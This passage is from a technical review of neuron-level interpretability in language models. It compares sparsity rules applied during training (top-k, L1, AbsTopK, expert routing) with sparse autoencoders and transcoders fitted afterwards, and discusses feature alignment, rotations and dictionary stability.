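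Part of this compactness follows from the top-k rule. With eight active neurons in each of five layers, a ten-token prompt can activate at most 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons. *Sparse Transformer* gives no such counts for its dense baselines. Arora and colleagues also found small groups of MLP neurons with clear roles in ordinary language models. For example, when a question led from a city to the capital of its state, some groups represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer. The models and tasks differ too much to compare circuit sizes directly, but small circuits of neurons do not require a top-k rule.

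The team also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers of 8,192. They estimated how strongly each dense neuron responded when each sparse neuron was active. For a typical dense neuron, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the total estimated response. One dense neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", and expressions of time after "upon". This shows how compression can produce polysemantic neurons, but the dense layer also lacked the sparse layer's top-k rule. A dense copy with all 8,192 neurons would show whether removing the rule is enough to mix the features.

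### Chess models with labelled features

Unlike the true features of children's stories, the position of every piece in a chess game is known. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer language models on written records of chess games and looked for neurons in the MLP of layer 6 that indicated properties of the board. For each property, they took the neuron that detected it with the highest F1 score. This score is high only if the neuron fires on most positions with the property and on few without it. They then averaged these best scores to get a single figure for the layer.

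Replacing the usual GELU activation function with a ReLU, or adding a top-k rule, typically raised this figure, and the gains were larger in bigger models. The sparsest layers did not always score highest. Wider layers also scored higher, but a wider layer has more neurons to choose from, so its best detectors would improve somewhat even if the typical neuron did not. This bias does not affect comparisons of sparsity at a given width.

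This is better evidence that features align with neurons than a drop in entropy is, because the labels come from the rules of chess rather than from the neurons themselves. A neuron can still score higher as a detector of a rare property just because it fires rarely, and a comparison with a layer that has the same sparsity but random weights would measure this effect. The F1 score also gives little information about a neuron's weaker activations if they fall below the threshold for counting it as active.

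### Sparse weights and sparse activations

Gao and colleagues combined an activation rule, AbsTopK, with a strict limit on weights. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. AbsTopK keeps the largest quarter of the values, by magnitude, at each of several points, including the MLP neurons and the values each block reads from or writes to the residual stream, but not the stream itself. At this setting, a random direction in a wide layer loses about 28% of its squared length, so the rule gives axis-aligned directions only a fairly mild advantage.

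The limit on weights also creates a preferred basis. Rotating the residual stream requires a matching change to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and this change generally fills a sparse matrix with non-zero entries. The limit therefore rules out nearly all rotations. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that the kurtosis of the stream's activations rose as the weights became sparser.

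They tested the models on 20 simple Python coding tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as many neurons and other units as they could while keeping performance at a set level, then counted the remaining connections. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss. The difference can't be attributed to AbsTopK, because the sparse weights reduce the number of connections by themselves and also make activations sparser.

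Gao and colleagues isolated the activation rule in a separate experiment by varying the share of active values while holding the numbers of non-zero weights and total parameters fixed. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but too much made it worse. The chess models showed a similar pattern, though circuit size is a less direct measure of alignment than a match with labelled features. Gao and colleagues also found that models with sparse weights could keep more activations non-zero before their features became polysemantic, which suggests that the two kinds of sparsity can partly replace each other.

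Even with both, some units had several meanings. In the circuit for closing strings, some units kept the same meaning across the general training data, but others did not. In harder tasks, concepts were often spread over a few units that also did other things. Gao and colleagues thought a small amount of superposition might be useful to the model, or that their layers might still be too narrow. Widening the layers would add to the computation these models need, which is already 100 to 1,000 times that of dense models of similar ability.

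A neuron in a weight-sparse model can also look more mixed before its activation function than after it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron whose input reaches almost 4 on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced", and falls to about −7 on "is" and "are". The GELU outputs practically zero at −7, so the next layer receives a signal for the verbs of speech but almost none for "is" and "are". The neuron's average input is −2, where the output is also close to zero, so its output is near zero on most words even without a top-k rule.

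### Mixtures of experts

Many language models divide their MLP layers into separate blocks called experts. For each token, a small network called the router scores every expert, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores. Yang and colleagues point out that such a layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP in which most neurons are zero on any given token.

However, this sparsity applies to whole blocks of neurons, and the standard router's choice of expert does not depend on how the neurons inside it are arranged. Routing therefore separates one expert's neurons from another's but does not favour particular axes within an expert. Any such preference has to come from the activation function or the optimiser.

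Yang and colleagues added sparsity inside the experts by using ReLUs and by sending each token to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. To avoid running every expert first, they estimate the number of active neurons as

D × Φ(μ/σ),

where D is the number of neurons in the expert, μ and σ are the estimated mean and standard deviation of the values entering its ReLUs, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, the estimate is 1,024 if μ is zero and about 325 if μ is one standard deviation below zero. The formula treats the expert's weights as random Gaussian draws, which is only a rough description after training. Because gradients pass through the estimate, the routing also encourages experts to become sparser during training.

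*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are significantly less polysemantic than those in dense MLP layers, and associates this with sparse routing. The reason may simply be that the router sends each expert a narrow range of tokens, so each neuron has fewer unrelated things to respond to, whether or not its direction has moved closer to a feature. It would be useful to compare these neurons with a dense model's neurons given the same restricted range of tokens.

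### Sparse coding inside the network

An L1 penalty can also shape how a layer computes its activations without appearing in the training loss. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, did this in a model called CRATE. They replaced each MLP with two steps of a standard method for sparse coding. Let z be the layer's input, D a matrix of learned directions, a the vector of neuron activations and η a step size. Starting from a = 0, each step replaces a by

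ReLU(a + ηDᵀ(z − Da) − ηλ),

and the layer's output is Da. With a suitable step size, repeating this many times would solve the same L1 problem as the locally competitive algorithm, but with non-negative activations. The first step is an ordinary ReLU layer in which all neurons share the same negative bias. The second adds lateral inhibition between neurons with overlapping directions.

Two steps may not be enough for the competition to finish. In the earlier example, with three units in a plane, an input of (1, 1) and λ = 0.1, only the third unit is active in the settled state, at 1.31. Two steps with η = 0.5 give activations of about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.67, so all three units are still active. A network can adapt its directions to two steps during training, but the L1 problem's guarantees about sparsity no longer apply to the result.

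Bai and Ma compared CRATE with GPT-2-style models of one to 12 layers, keeping the ratio of hidden neurons to layer input size the same. CRATE scored up to 103% higher on automated tests of neuron explanations, but scores of this general kind can fail to distinguish trained transformers from random ones. CRATE also differs from GPT-2 in its attention layers, where each head uses one matrix for queries, keys and values. Measuring what sparse coding contributes would require a version with CRATE's attention and ordinary MLPs.

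### L1 compared with top-k

There is little direct evidence on whether an L1 penalty or a top-k rule aligns features better in language models. Yang and colleagues tried L1 in their chess models but dropped it because it was hard to tune and did not reduce the number of active neurons. In contrast, the L1 penalty Cetin and colleagues used left very few neurons active.

Training details, such as the scaling escape or the choice between a ReLU and a GELU, could explain the difference. But Cetin and colleagues wanted faster models, and a count of active neurons does not show what the neurons represent.

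The essay *Training for Interpretability* compares top-k with an L1 penalty in a small language model and favours top-k. But it used one run per setting, and about 60% of neurons were active under L1 compared with 10% under top-k, so the result may reflect the amount of sparsity more than the type of rule. Separating these effects would require tuning λ and k until both models had the same average number of active neurons. The models would also need similar shares of dead neurons, since a layer that loses a third of its neurons is effectively narrower. The chess labels would then be a good way to compare the neurons.

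## Sparsity in training compared with sparsity in a dictionary fitted afterwards

Most language models have no sparsity rule, and training one with such a rule usually makes it worse at its task. Researchers who want a sparse description of an existing model therefore tend to leave its weights alone and fit a sparse autoencoder to its activations. If h is a recorded activation vector, the autoencoder computes

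f = σ(Eh + b) and ĥ = Df + c,

where E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, b and c are biases, and σ is a ReLU or a top-k function. With a ReLU, training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

Top-k makes the L1 penalty unnecessary. The list f usually has many more entries, or units, than h has neurons. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and they normally have length 1 so that training can't lower the L1 penalty just by shrinking f and enlarging D to compensate.

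### Rotating the network and rotating the dictionary

As mentioned earlier, an autoencoder can compensate for any rotation R of the network's activations. If we replace h by Rh, E by ERᵀ, D by RD and c by Rc, the encoder computes

σ(ERᵀRh + b) = σ(Eh + b) = f,

as before, and the decoder's output becomes RDf + Rc = Rĥ. Rotation preserves lengths, so the error ‖Rh − Rĥ‖² equals ‖h − ĥ‖², and the columns of RD still have length 1. The loss is the same for any sparsity rule that acts only on f.

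A network with one feature per neuron and a rotated version of it allow equally good dictionaries, with the same dictionary units active on every input. In practice, Adam might introduce a slight dependence on the neuron axes.

A linear autoencoder without a sparsity rule allows any rotation of f, so reconstruction alone cannot identify individual features (*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, 2026). A sparsity rule removes this freedom because rotating a sparse code generally destroys its sparsity (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). The rule therefore selects axes for f, just as a sparsity rule inside a network selects axes for h.

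A dictionary can still reveal existing alignment. If a network's features lie on its neuron axes, many columns of D should lie there too, and the autoencoder's objective does not otherwise favor those axes.

### What else differs between the two settings

| | Rule applied while the network trains | Dictionary fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Main loss | Task loss, such as cross-entropy | Squared reconstruction error |
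| Width | Extra neurons make the network slower | Any width, with no effect on the network |
| Cost to performance | Often a higher task loss | None, but part of h remains unexplained |
| A new random seed changes | The network and its neurons | Only the dictionary |
| Later layers read | The sparse neurons | h, not f |

Sparsity can have large drawbacks both in training and in a dictionary fitted afterwards. The top-k rule in *TopK Language Models*, for example, raised perplexity substantially. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) fitted dictionaries of 16,384 units to the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2. With 64 units active at a time, these reconstructed 89% of the variance. GPT-2 was unaffected, but it still used the 11% that the dictionaries missed.

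Cross-entropy can favor mixed neurons when neurons are scarce, and squared error does not. But squared error weights directions by how much the activations vary along them, whether or not the network uses them. A direction with 1% of the variance could decide the next token, yet leaving it out of the dictionary would add only one percentage point to the unexplained variance.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

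A dictionary is most useful if the network's own neurons do not already give a sparse description. Arora and colleagues tested whether they do in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model without an added sparsity rule, using subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher score than "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the difference in score between the two verb forms. They then kept the neurons with the largest contributions, set all the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the difference remained on 40 new pairs.

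Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller when they used the MLP neurons than when they used the coordinates of the MLP's output. Only the neurons have an elementwise activation function, but they also outnumber the output coordinates, so the privileged basis may not explain the whole difference.

The method of estimating contributions also affected the comparison. With integrated gradients, a standard method, neurons gave somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder units did. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which holds the attention patterns, the normalisation and the nonlinear part of each activation function at their values for the given input. This simplifies the model enough that one backward pass can estimate every contribution. About 200 neurons then preserved nearly all of the difference between the verb forms, and removing them eliminated nearly all of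 it. This matched the autoencoders fitted to the MLP outputs, even though a circuit of autoencoder units could also include the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Tests on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

Single neurons could also have large effects. On most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", rescaling one neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

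The neurons in a small circuit need not each have a single meaning, since each may do other things on other texts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared how distinctly autoencoder units and a model's own neurons respond to different concepts. In both Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1, the autoencoder units separated the concepts better.

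### A sparse layer that imitates an existing one

An intermediate option is to train a new, wider MLP layer to reproduce an existing layer's outputs from its inputs, with an L1 penalty on the new layer's neurons. The original network stays fixed, as with a dictionary, but the sparse neurons compute the layer's function instead of reconstructing its activations.

One small experiment did this for a two-layer language model trained on children's stories. The new layer had 16,384 neurons, four times as many as the original. About 29% of the new neurons had outgoing weights that pointed in nearly the same direction as those of an original neuron, which is slightly more than one copy per original neuron on average. The copies fired often and were no easier to interpret than the originals. The remaining neurons fired rarely and were more likely to have a clear meaning.

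An autoencoder of the same width had a reconstruction error of 1.08, compared with 3.30 for the new layer with the weakest penalty tried, and its units scored higher when the experimenter rated 50 from each by hand. Strengthening the penalty at first made the rarely firing neurons contribute more, but then neurons began to die. In a similar experiment on a four-layer model, a strong penalty almost eliminated the copies, and each new layer still recovered 81% to 96% of the loss that removing the original layer would cause. The copies may therefore result partly from too weak a penalty.

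Sparse layers of this kind are now called transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found copies of neurons in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They counted a unit as a copy if its incoming and outgoing weights both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In the later layers of the Gemma models, copies made up 6% of the units and 58% of all activations for the smallest model, and 37% of the units and 83% of all activations for the largest.

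A transcoder trains only on a layer's inputs and outputs, so nothing in its objective refers to the neurons between them. The copies are therefore good evidence that the neuron axes matter to what an ordinary MLP layer computes. They also recur when training starts from a different seed. In a transcoder with about 32,000 units, 94% of the copies had a close match in a second run, compared with about 9% of the other units. With a million units, the figures were 91% and about 1%. Slightly more than half of the recurring units in the largest transcoder were not copies, so Shabalin and Piotrowski's conclusion that only copies recur is too strong.

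They also built a sparse replacement for the MLP layers from the original neurons, by keeping the most active ones and training a linear map to correct the output. This replacement changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, although its reconstruction error was higher. Some of what a transcoder learns in order to reduce squared error therefore seems to matter little to the model's predictions.

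A neuron's strongest activations were about as coherent as a transcoder unit's, but its weaker ones were less coherent. Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for units that detected particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder unit responded most strongly to the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

### Residual streams that differ by a rotation

The residual stream can be rotated freely, whereas the neurons of an MLP layer can at most be reordered and rescaled. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, aligned separately trained GPT-2 models by rotating the residual stream and reordering the MLP neurons and attention heads. The loss then rose little or not at all along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

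If nothing fixes the residual stream's axes, models trained from different seeds should end up with different ones. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-dimensional stream. An autoencoder fitted to one version failed on the others, and in the later layers its reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best mapped one model's activations onto the other's. After this rotation, the same autoencoder reconstructed between 85% and 99% of the variance.

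The rotations looked random. For any rotation R in n dimensions, the sum of the squared entries of R − I, where I is the identity matrix, is

2n − 2 × (sum of the diagonal entries of R).

The diagonal sum of a random rotation is close to zero, so the square root should be about √1,024 = 32. It averaged 31.99 over all pairs of models and layers.

However, a random reordering of the axes would give almost the same number. McCann therefore searched for the reordering closest to each R. The distance between them was still 29.6, about what the same search would find for a random rotation. If R were a reordering with half the signs flipped, the distance would have been about 22.6, so the models do not differ just by a signed permutation either. This is consistent with de Varda and colleagues' comparison of 12 language models, in which a random rotation barely lowered the match between axes.

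It is less clear that the models share the same features after rotation. In a smaller model, McCann's autoencoder reconstructed 94% to 98% of the variance of random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Good reconstruction after a rotation may therefore show only that the two models have similar covariances. The correlation between individual autoencoder units' activity on the two Pythia models rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, which suggests partial agreement. The data also barely constrain the fit in directions where the activations hardly vary, so that part of R would look random in any case.

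One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. He fitted a separate autoencoder to each model and found that, before any rotation was applied, nearly every dictionary direction in the middle layers had a close match in the other dictionary, with an average cosine above 0.9. Among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions, the best match would typically have a cosine of about 0.16. McCann explains this by proposing that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates, but rotating the activations should rotate the decoder's directions too. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many units hardly changed during training. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoder units that were not copies of neurons stayed close to their starting weights.

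Repeating McCann's test on models trained with a top-k rule in the residual stream would help test whether the rule fixes the axes. If it does, the best map between two models trained from different seeds should be close to a reordering of the axes.

### Different dictionaries for the same network

Autoencoders fitted to the same network can learn different dictionaries if their random seeds differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) fitted autoencoders with 131,000 units to an MLP in Llama 3 8B and found that those trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their features.

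Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations. They called a unit stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table also includes JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each unit.

| Sparsity rule | Active units | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
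| L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| Top-k | 80 | 90% | 50% | 11.8% |

L1 gave the most stable dictionaries but explained less variance than top-k did with half as many active units. With top-k, stability fell as k rose. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a steeper drop, from about 64% of features being stable at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256. This fits the earlier argument that a top-k rule constrains the axes less as k grows.

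Longer training does not make every unit stable. In the main set-up of Gerasimov and colleagues, about 8% of units were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. These units contributed little to reconstruction or next-token prediction, and they tended to respond to punctuation or word fragments. Their directions occupied a lower-dimensional region than those of the stable units, and this region was similar from run to run.

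Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Units for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because many different sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally well, and the sparsity rule does little to determine which set an autoencoder learns.

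Stability at least distinguishes a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues fitted autoencoders to a GPT-2 with random weights, few units were stable, although automatic explanations of them could still score highly.

### When the best dictionary mixes concepts

A unit can appear in every run and still mix concepts, because mixing them may lower the autoencoder's loss. Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length 1, each representing a concept that is either on or off. A top-1 dictionary with only these two directions has a squared error of 1 whenever both concepts are on. Adding a third unit with the direction (a + b)/√2 removes the error. That unit wins when both concepts are on, and each of the other two wins when only its own concept is on.

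*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* generalises this. With perpendicular concepts of this kind and one concept per unit, each active concept either uses a unit or adds 1 to the squared error. The average number of active units plus the average error therefore equals the average number of active concepts. Only a dictionary whose units mix concepts can lower that sum. In one simulation, a dictionary started with nearly one concept per unit, but its directions rotated away from the concepts as its error fell during training.

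Hierarchies of concepts cause a related problem. Suppose a specific concept s occurs only when a more general concept g does, but g sometimes occurs alone. For example, g might be text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and s the digits in such text. If the directions of g and s are perpendicular, separate units for them, each with activation 1, have a total L1 penalty of 2λ when both are on. Replacing the unit for s with one in the direction (g + s)/√2 lowers this to about 1.41λ and leaves the penalty for g alone unchanged. The unit for g is then off whenever s is present, even though g is present too.

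Dorrell (2026) proves a general version of this for L1 dictionaries in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. In an optimal dictionary, no unit is active only when another unit is also active, so a general concept and a special case of it cannot each have their own unit. Dorrell also shows that as a dictionary becomes extremely wide, it keeps dividing concepts until every distinct direction in the data has its own unit. An L1 penalty on a network's own neurons similarly favors mixing correlated features, as the earlier example showed.

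These effects depend on which concepts occur together in the data used to fit the dictionary. Dorrell found that real autoencoders met his conditions on their training data, but increasingly violated them on data that differed more from it.
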